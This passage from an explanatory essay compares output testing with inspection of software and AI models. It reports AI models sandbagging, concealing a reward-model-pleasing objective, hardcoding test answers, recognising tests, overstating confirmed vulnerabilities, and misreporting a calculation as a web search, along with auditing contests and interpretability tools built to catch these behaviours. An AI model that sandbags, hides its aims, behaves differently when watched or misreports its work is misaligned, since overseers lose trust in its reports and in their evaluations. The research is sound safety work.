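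Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, though they were better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

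Agents that use other software are harder to test in this way, because an untested model might delete real files or send real emails. In a trial with OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers used a second model to simulate the responses of the files and programs that the agent tried to use. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model a copy of the original code, records of the original session and other help, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

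Replaying conversations has limits that more realism won't remove. If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 replies, the rule of three excludes only rates above three in 100,000, and ChatGPT writes far more than 100,000 replies. The conversations also come from people using an older model. They are unlikely to include a situation in which a more capable model could do serious damage for the first time, because no model has yet had that opportunity.

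OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors generally cannot see real conversations because these are private. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions are still accurate enough for an auditor to notice a large change without the developer's records.

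A developer can also watch a system in use and learn from what goes wrong. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks after a series of incidents. It then built tests from those incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single actions, since a harmless-looking step can be part of a harmful plan. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the tests measured the right thing. But OpenAI changed several safeguards at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. Monitoring also detected the original problems only after they had happened.

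### When inspection would be necessary

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume that models always recognise tests and that this always affects black-box results. That may be prudent for the most dangerous systems, but it overstates what current models do. Suppressing Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested made only a modest difference, and a replay of an ordinary conversation looks almost exactly like real use.

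Inspection has been useful. Anthropic would not otherwise have known that Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognising tests without saying so. But to show that inspection is necessary, someone would have to establish that a dangerous difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use could not be detected from its outputs in time to prevent serious harm.

To test whether inspection is needed to catch systems that behave differently in use, researchers could train several models to misbehave only in what seems to be real use, mix them with normal models, and ask two teams to find them. One team would get only outputs, including replayed conversations and records from monitored use, and the other would also get the models' activations. If the first team kept missing the faulty models and the second found most of them without accusing many normal ones, that would be strong evidence that inspection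 was necessary for faults of that kind. If the first team found them only in the records from monitored use, whether inspection was necessary would depend on how much harm the models had already done by then. Finding the fault after release might be acceptable for a chatbot that falsely reports having searched the web, but not for a system that controls a power station, where a single bad decision might do unacceptable harm.

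The result would also depend on how well the planted faults resembled real ones and whether the first team could make its tests convincing. It is easy to make a model more suspicious, as peralice did by adding a sentence to the prompt. Making it less suspicious is harder, because a model that is suspicious of a situation has no reason to trust a sentence saying that it is real. Researchers with access to the activations can try to suppress the suspicion directly and then observe what the model does. Here, inspection serves mainly to produce better output evidence.

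## What reading program code finds that running the program misses

Hausman's remark was about ordinary programs, which people write and other people can read. Since the 1970s, software engineers have compared reading such programs with running them, usually by counting how many known faults programmers find with each method.

### Seventy-four programmers and 34 faults

The best-known experiment, Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), compared three methods of testing software. The participants were 32 professionals with an average of ten years' experience, from NASA and a contractor, and 42 University of Maryland students. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total, most of them accidental mistakes by the original programmers.

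Code readers had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece did, built a description of the whole program from that, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program but not see the code. Structural testers had the code and chose inputs that would together run every statement in it. They got the specification only afterwards, and then checked the outputs against it. Each person used all three methods, each on a different program.

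| Method | Professionals: faults found per program | Professionals: faults found per hour | Students, 1982: per program | Students, 1983: per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 | 4.10 | 3.00 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 | 4.45 | 3.77 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 | 3.28 | 3.08 |

Reading did clearly better than functional and structural testing only among the professionals, who had mostly used functional testing before and believed it worked best. Among the 1982 students, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. Among the 1983 students, the differences between the techniques could have been due to chance.

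The methods also found different faults. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program is written on a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers found 31%. One program for arranging text into lines filled its empty input buffer with the letter z. Another part of the program treated a z in the first position as a sign that the buffer was still empty, so the program ignored any real line beginning with z. A tester would find this fault only by happening to type such a line, but a reader could notice it by comparing the two parts of the code.

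Functional testers found about two thirds of control faults, in which the program takes the wrong path, while code readers found about 43%. One such fault made the same program print a stray blank before the first word, which is obvious to anyone who looks at the output.

Every fault would have shown up in the outputs if someone had chosen the right input, so finding them did not require reading the code. But the testers' inputs exposed only 68% of the faults, and the testers noticed about 70% of those, so they found just under half of all the faults. The structural and functional testers ran 97% of the statements on average, but people who ran more of the code did not find more faults.

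The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found only about 50%. Code readers' estimates followed their actual success fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), while functional testers' estimates had no relationship to theirs. Someone deciding whether a program is ready for use needs to know roughly how many faults were missed, and the code readers had a much better idea of this than the functional testers.

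### Later experiments with students

Reading has done less well since then. Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, repeated the experiment with 47 students and found the three methods about equally effective when used alone and much more effective when combined.

Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran a version of Basili and Selby's experiment eight times at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. The two kinds of testing exposed a given fault 79% and 78% of the time, and reading found it 47% of the time. But the comparison favours testing, because testers only had to write a test that would make the fault visible, whereas readers had to report the fault. If these testers had overlooked 30% of the visible failures, as Basili and Selby's did, their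 79% would have fallen to about 55%, not far above the readers' 47%.

Who does the work may matter more in code reading than in functional testing. Across Basili and Selby's groups, functional testers found between 3.8 and 4.5 faults per program, while readers found between 3.0 and 5.1, and the professional readers found the most. The groups did not all work on the same programs, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Hausman's requirement that the mechanic be competent.

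Runeson and Andrews found that testing detected more defects, while inspection traced more of the detected ones to their cause. A tester who sees a wrong answer still has to find the line responsible. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods* and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They recommended inspection for requirements and designs, which nobody can run, and testing for code.

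### AI models as code readers

AI models can now read far more code than people have time for. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short Python and Java programs, along with what each program was supposed to do. The models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. One faulty program was meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 35 and 21, it replaced them with 14 and 21, then kept repeating that pair forever. Claude Haiku 5.5 traced these steps, named the faulty line and corrected it.

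The models also rejected many programs that had passed the strongest public tests. Farrag checked these and found real defects in 39 that nobody had recognised as faulty. A model had already identified the defect in 29 of them. Many were Java programs that failed on very large or negative numbers, which the tests did not include. Since Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, the result does not show how many such defects the models missed. Giving the models the results of running each program on the examples in its instructions made little difference to their verdicts.

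Farrag also found that the test code supplied with one widely used collection of programs defined checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. Test results are reliable only if the test code is correct, so someone has to read that code too.

Readers can't find a fault unless they know what the program should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year error, in one set of functions. On faults that required specialist knowledge, AI reviewers without a specification found anywhere from none to all. The paper describes a function that estimated an interest rate by the wrong method. All five reviews of it criticized something else and called the method correct.

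Changes to large programs are harder to judge. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three Claude models to review 55 faulty changes to Django, a system for building websites. All 55 had passed a benchmark's tests. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but even the most careful setting accepted 45% of them. This figure probably overstates the models' errors, because in 32 cases the written request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

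Reading code has had its most striking successes in security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for much of the internet. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices, numbers them from zero, and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with 65,535 meaning "no slice". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, but an attacker can make one with 65,536. The last slice is then number 65,535, so the program treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

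Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's figures in PiunikaWeb (2026). Running a line shows only whether it works for the values it received, and random video files almost never contain enough slices to trigger the flaw. Anthropic's model found it after 16 years. Human reviewers had also missed it, so open code alone had not been enough.

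The model read the code for possible vulnerabilities, then ran the program to see whether it could cause a crash. *AnyPoC* (2026) likewise treats AI bug reports as hypotheses until a test confirms them. Confirmation is needed because the model's reports can be wrong. Its report on curl, a file-transfer program of 176,000 lines, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one survived the maintainers' review, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

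### What neither method can do

Dijkstra wanted every possible multiplication by his circuit to be right. In the same notes, he remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. His remark is about certainty, so it does not conflict with the rule of three, which only bounds how often a program fails.

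Reading a program's code can make a few tests enough to prove that the program is correct. Suppose a program should compute a certain formula of the form ax² + bx + c, and its code shows that it computes some formula of that form. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x, so correct answers for three different values prove that the program is correct for every x. Someone who had seen only those three answers could not rule out errors for other values.

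Reading code also has a limit in principle. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide from the code of every program whether it has that behavior. For example, suppose a checker could detect, for every program, whether it ever prints "refuse". To find out whether a program P ever finishes, someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "refuse". The new program would print "refuse" if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P does. But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

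Rice's theorem is one of the mathematical limits behind Kroll's doubts about disclosing code, but it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular program, such as the ten-line loan rule. A checker can also get around it by sometimes answering "don't know". The theorem doesn't favour testing either, since someone who watches a program run for a year without finishing still doesn't know whether it will finish tomorrow.

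### Proving that a program is correct

Engineers can go beyond reading and prove that a program meets its specification for every input. The corrected version of the greatest common divisor function shows how. It starts with two positive whole numbers and repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder when a is divided by b:

(35, 21) → (21, 14) → (14, 7) → (7, 0)

When the second number reaches 0, the first is the answer. Since r equals a minus a multiple of b, any number that divides both a and b also divides r, and any number that divides both b and r also divides a. Each step therefore leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. The remainder is always smaller than b, so the second number shrinks at every step and must eventually reach 0. These two facts prove the function correct for infinitely many pairs. The second fact doesn't hold for the faulty version,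 because its second number stays at 21.

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs that programs are correct would not make people much more confident in real programs. Mathematicians trust a theorem, they said, because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it. A proof about a large program would be so long and dull that nobody would do this, and its mistakes would go unnoticed.

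Proof checkers such as Lean have largely resolved the worry about mistakes in individual steps, because they check every step mechanically. People still have to read the specification. Suppose someone proves that the loan program never approves an applicant whose recorded number of defaults is above zero. If the bank records a missing credit history as −1, the program can approve a person with ten defaults whose history is missing, and the proof will still be valid.

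The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves. Many computer scientists replied angrily that they had never claimed otherwise. They assumed in their proofs that the machine followed its specification.

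Both sides were partly right. The proof above assumes ordinary whole numbers, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. Such differences between the proof and the machine caused some of the faults that Farrag found. But engineers can include the limit in the proof, and proofs have been reliable in practice. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah ran millions of random programs through compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. They found faults in every compiler they tested, but the faults in CompCert, a compiler developed with a proof of correctness, were in parts that the proof did not cover.

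### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of unintended acceleration. Software controlled the throttle, so American regulators asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers read more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation, according to Lexus Enthusiast (2011). Unlike the researchers who read Volkswagen's code, they had no successful test to guide their search.

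In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that faulty electronics caused large unintended accelerations. The known causes were pedals that stuck or became trapped. But the investigators wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove the software free of errors, and that the lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it (quoted in Emison, 2011). Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that regulators had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how they and NASA had reached their conclusions.

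Lawyers for crash victims later gained access to the code for their own experts. One of those experts, the software engineer Michael Barr, testified in October 2013 in an Oklahoma trial about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. He said a single corrupted bit in memory could stop one of the software's tasks, leaving the throttle open and disabling several safeguards. He also said the car's memory lacked the error correction NASA had believed was there. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

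NASA's and Barr's findings conflict less than they seem to, because NASA reported finding no evidence that the electronics had caused such accelerations, while Barr testified that they could. A corrupted bit leaves no trace once the car restarts, so neither reading the code nor testing another Camry could establish what happened in that crash. Reading the code was most useful for showing that one fault could defeat several safeguards at once, a weakness that Toyota could fix whether or not it had ever hurt anyone.

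### DNA software in criminal courts

Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix help investigators interpret DNA from several people, or in amounts too small for older methods. They calculate a likelihood ratio:

P(DNA evidence if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA evidence if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of one million means that the evidence is a million times as probable if the suspect contributed.

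Laboratories validate these programs on mixtures of DNA from known people. They can also test large ratios. If the calculation is right, a sample should give a ratio of a million or more for at most one in a million unrelated people, and a laboratory can check this by comparing the sample with many millions of simulated profiles. Such tests can reveal a serious error without anyone reading the code, but they cover only the kinds of sample that the laboratory thought to include.

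Corey Pickett was charged in New Jersey with taking part in a shooting that killed one person and injured a ten-year-old girl. DNA from two guns and a ski mask did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns, the Associated Press (2021) reported. His lawyers asked for the program's source code, which the developer considered a trade secret, and the trial judge refused.

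The appeal court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). An independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether the evidence was admissible, according to *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) by Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief in favour of access. The court called independent review of source code "critical" in appropriate cases, especially when someone's liberty is at stake, as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

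Other courts have accepted validation without disclosure of the code. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeal court held, in *Commonwealth v. Foley*, that scientists can validate a computerised process even if its source code is not public. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* in 2022, although the defence had not seen the code. New Jersey prosecutors have since defended STRmix by pointing to the many tests run on known samples, and have objected that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program.

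That criticism of the experts is fair, but reading a program can reveal different things from running it. In 2016 a federal judge gave the defence access to the code of another program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool. An engineer who read the code found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations in a way users might not notice. The evidence about STRmix is more contested. STRmix (2021), a rebuttal published by the program's developer, disputes several statements about it in the briefs in Pickett's case.

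A court can use both kinds of evidence. Validation can show how often a program gives misleading results on samples like the defendant's. An expert with the code can look for conditions that the validation missed, then run the program to see whether they affect its results. TrueAllele's developer has said that reading all 170,000 lines of its code would take more than eight years at ten lines an hour. But an expert could concentrate on the parts that handled the sample in the case, and AI models can now help with the rest.

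### From written code to learned weights

AI systems still contain plenty of ordinary code, which prepares inputs, runs the network and acts on the outputs. Engineers can read that code for faults such as the zero that the stroke program entered for a missing blood pressure reading. AI models also increasingly write programs, which people can read and test without understanding the model that wrote them.

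People can't read a neural network's weights the way they read program code, and developers often train a network because nobody can specify the task exactly. For example, no one has written down which arrangements of pixels show melanoma.

Dijkstra's limit applies unchanged to networks. Rice's theorem strictly does not apply, because a network with a fixed size and a fixed set of possible inputs always finishes, and someone could in principle try every input. In practice, there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, even if each is only a small photograph.

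A reader can still prove some limited claims from a network's weights. In Liu and Yang's network with 105 weights, age affects the prediction through two weights in each of the eight units, one before the function tanh and one after it. Tanh always rises when its input rises, so if the two weights have the same sign in all eight units, a higher age can never lower the predicted risk, whatever the other ten facts about the patient are. A reader can establish this from 16 numbers, whereas testing the network on any practical number of patients would not prove it.

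A developer could do the same check for asthma in a network of this form trained on the pneumonia records. If the two weights had opposite signs in all eight units, the developer would have proved that the network treated asthma as protective for every patient. The signs would more likely be mixed, and the developer would then have to do a longer calculation or go back to entering the same patient twice.

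## What looking inside a learned model finds that querying it misses

A person can prove properties of a network with 105 weights by checking the signs of the weights, but nobody can do that for a network with billions. People inspect larger networks with tools that summarise the weights or activations. The best evidence on whether these tools help comes from contests in which auditors search for planted faults, some by looking inside the model and others only by querying it.

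### Faults in stroke models

Liu and Yang planted one fault in each of 24 copies of their stroke models and mixed these with eight clean models. Some faults lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others made the predicted risk jump or drop suddenly above a certain age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, which could invent patients and see what a model predicted for them. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them.

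GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were of the same fault, the smallest of the reversals.

Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of the two clean neural networks. In every audit it had to write a formula imitating the model, and they scored the formula on a scale where 1 means a perfect imitation. It scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. This comparison covers only two networks and doesn't show whether weights would have helped to find a planted fault.

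*Computation, not weight access*, their earlier study with simulated patients, supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra used a calculator to look for relationships planted in networks of up to 38,401 weights. It succeeded in all 39 runs, and did as well with only the networks' predictions as with the weights. Without the calculator, it had to read the weights as a list of numbers. It succeeded with 353 weights, but with 3,457 it found one kind of relationship, in which two laboratory values raised the risk only together, in one of three runs.

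Queries worked well in the stroke models partly because the faults were large. Each underestimated group contained between 6% and 13% of the patients, so a random sample of 100 patients would miss the smallest group only about once in 500 tries. Within the group, the fault lowered a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. A fault that affected one patient in a million would be much harder to find with queries.

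GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the reports that failed described something real but very small, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that did not seem to be in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, so a hospital could not conclude from such a report that its model was faulty. The order in which it listed problems helped somewhat, because the planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

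Liu and Yang wrote a simple script that did even better, finding all 24 faults with no failed reports. But they already knew which kinds of fault to look for, and they gave the script a list of established risk factors.

### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, ran a contest in which the fault to be found was a hidden motive. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to give whatever answers its training data implied reward models would score highly, and to conceal that aim. The data included invented research describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate and scoring answers lower for advising people to see a doctor.

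Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send messages to the model, did not.

The result is weaker evidence for inspection than it looks, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and we can't tell which of them mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work had depended crucially on the training data. Access to the data (outside-the-box access, in Casper and colleagues' terms) may therefore have helped more than access to the weights (white-box access). One team's failure is also weak evidence that nobody could have found the objective by sending messages.

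### Models that did badly on purpose

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. A model that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on such a test, would look safer than it was. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models that sandbagged and another try to catch them.

The builders produced five models. Two scored far below their ability on some tests, and three performed honestly. The builders could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

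The auditors had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. Random guessing would have got two or three right. Reading the answers helped little, because the sandbaggers' answers resembled those of a genuinely weaker model and the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. A classifier for detecting deception from the activations correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests. But it also flagged honest models, apparently because of habits like the double negatives, and the auditors couldn't tell which flags were correct.

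The auditors then got another 80 hours and were allowed to train the models further. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance, exposing the one the auditors had missed. It also improved some of the honest models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer could use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. The training requires access to the weights, but the evidence it produces is a test score.

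After the contest, the two teams tried other methods together, and several ways of reading activations looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that the auditors could have won. People who know the answers can keep adjusting a method until it produces the right ones. A useless method that labels each of the five models at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, but someone who tries 20 such methods has a 47% chance that at least one will.

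The contest was also small, with one team of auditors and five models. The builders trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the auditors had no written reasoning about the decision to read. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch if it wrote out its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

### Fifty-six models with secret habits

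In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the contest hundreds of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with public weights. Each had one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing references when asked about AI safety. The models rarely admitted these habits.

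The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the habit and succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits by chatting alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different documents, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This can reveal things that a model avoids saying in conversation. Without the helper, the same technique did no better than chatting, mainly because the auditor seldom used it.

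The tools that required access to activations had mixed results. The table shows the average change in success rate for five of them, compared with chatting.

| How the model learned its habit | Resistance to admitting it | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the habit | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
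| From documents describing the habit | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The best query tools beat the white-box tools even on the models in the top row. On the models in the bottom row, no tool of either kind improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can make an auditor less successful by distracting it. One white-box tool altered models' activations to try to make them more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The auditor spent time investigating these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

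For some habits, though, looking inside made a large difference. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one of these models, the auditor found the habit once in 16 attempts by chatting, eight times with a tool that lists the concepts active in the model, and 14 times with one that describes activations in words. Two of the query tools did slightly better, with 15 each. Another model gave nothing but praise to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools exposed this, but a query tool that made the model write the user's messages did, because the users it invented repeatedly mentioned working there.

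These results may reflect the auditor's limits as much as the tools' limits. In one case, the model had a habit of writing programs that simply contained the expected answers, and the activations pointed clearly to programming tests with fixed inputs and outputs. The auditor asked general questions about coding and never made the connection. That auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, and a stronger one might get more out of the same evidence.

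The benchmark also does not measure how often a tool would lead someone to accuse a normal model, because all 56 models have a planted habit and nine wrong guesses out of ten carry no penalty. Taylor and colleagues' auditors failed at this part of the job. The researchers also trained each habit into the model on purpose, so it may have left clearer traces than a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training.

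### A fault that nobody planted

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He was actually watching his questioners, whose posture changed when he reached the right number. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found image classifiers that succeeded in a similar way.

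One classifier recognised horses in a well-known collection of 9,963 photographs and performed excellently on test pictures. To see how, the researchers worked backwards from its score for "horse", dividing the score among the parts of the calculation that had produced it until every pixel had a share. The shares added up to the score. For some of the pictures, the largest shares were far from the horse, in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source that nobody had noticed.

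They confirmed this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier became much less sure that the photograph showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, and its answers hardly changed when the tag was removed.

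More test pictures from the same collection would not have revealed the shortcut, because they had the tags too. Without a map of the pixels, somebody could still have cut out the tag and watched the output, but they would have needed a reason to suspect it. Inspection showed people which test to run, as it did with the date program.

People can also miss what such maps show. The neural network that did well on horses had a shortcut of its own for aeroplanes. The software made pictures square by filling in their edges, and the filling around an aeroplane was usually plain blue sky, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups. Such maps also don't explain why a model chose its answer, as Rudin showed with her husky.

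### Why people can't read the weights directly

Most tools for reading language models work on activations, although weights seem the natural place to start because they stay the same for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal of reading a network as people read a computer program, and two obstacles to it.

One difficulty in reading a network is that a single unit usually takes part in several unrelated jobs. A unit might respond to both legal language and the names of birds, so no single description of it is right. A second difficulty remains even if researchers separate these jobs. A network represents far more concepts than it can keep apart, so the weights can imply a strong connection between two concepts that never occur together in real text. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the connection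 has a purpose, when it is useless or slightly harmful. Turner and colleagues studied such connections in a network with a single layer, whereas commercial models have dozens.

### Probes

The simplest way to read activations is a probe, which looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose she wants to detect deception. She collects examples of honest and deceptive answers, records the model's activations h₁, h₂ and so on for each, and fits a formula:

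score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The numbers w and b are chosen so that deceptive answers score high and honest ones low. This is the same logistic regression that doctors use for stroke patients, with activations in place of facts about the patient. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra compute.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If most of the deceptive ones are also long or awkwardly phrased, it may detect length or awkwardness instead of deception, which would explain how double negatives could set off the deception probe in Taylor and colleagues' contest. Even an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. In ten million answers, it will flag 99 deceptive ones and about 100,000 honest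 ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore suggests using probes as a first filter that takes little compute, then examining what they flag with slower, more thorough methods.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can't reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly for that purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

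activations ≈ baseline + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across all the activations, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder is trained to make the sum close to the real activations while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Nobody specifies in advance which features it should find. Afterwards, a person or another AI model reads the passages in which a feature was strongest and names the feature, for example "AI regulation".

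Errors can enter at each step. The autoencoder's sum of features never matches the model's activations exactly, and the missing part may matter. An idea that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may not get a feature. A feature's name is a guess based on a few examples, and the feature may also respond to things missing from those examples.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalls that his team kept improving its scores for how well the autoencoders reproduced activations without learning whether they were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, it found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected. Simpler methods such as probes did better when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or alter.

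### Natural language autoencoders

The activation-reading method that Anthropic used to look for unspoken awareness of tests produces sentences instead of a list of features. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as partners. The verbaliser receives a set of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original activations. Training rewards both for getting the reconstruction close, which they measure as

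1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activations)

A score of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no better than guessing the mean. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser could in principle develop a private code that only its partner could decode. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. Another Claude model wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking. The researchers then checked for a code by rewording the paragraphs, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

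The paragraphs still contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Its statements were right more often about the general subject than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the readings for neighbouring words. Further training did not make false statements noticeably rarer. These checks cover only claims about the text, which the researchers could compare with the text itself. They had no such way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

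The verbaliser is also a large language model whose internals people can't read. It might describe conclusions it reached itself that were never in the activations, whereas a probe is too simple to do much of that. It also writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for every set of activations, so reading a whole conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens this way is impractical, and people have to choose which parts to examine.

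Despite these problems, the method helped uncover a hidden objective that earlier tools had not reliably found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the model with the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues' contest. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover why the model behaved strangely without seeing any training data. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed an odd use of chocolate, read the activations, and found the chocolate described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for pleasing a reward model.

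The result has limits. The autoencoder helped agents explain the strange behaviours but did not help them find many more. It worked when the researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network, but the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed an earlier marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the earlier scheme undervalued it. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of the model's training, they often found the invented research almost immediately, and reading activations added nothing.

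Other tools for reading activations need similar care. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that identifies the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. The original averaged measurements from many places in a text, and some were noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version works mainly by discarding those measurements, and it also removes words that appear in the results for no good reason.

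### Settling for partial understanding

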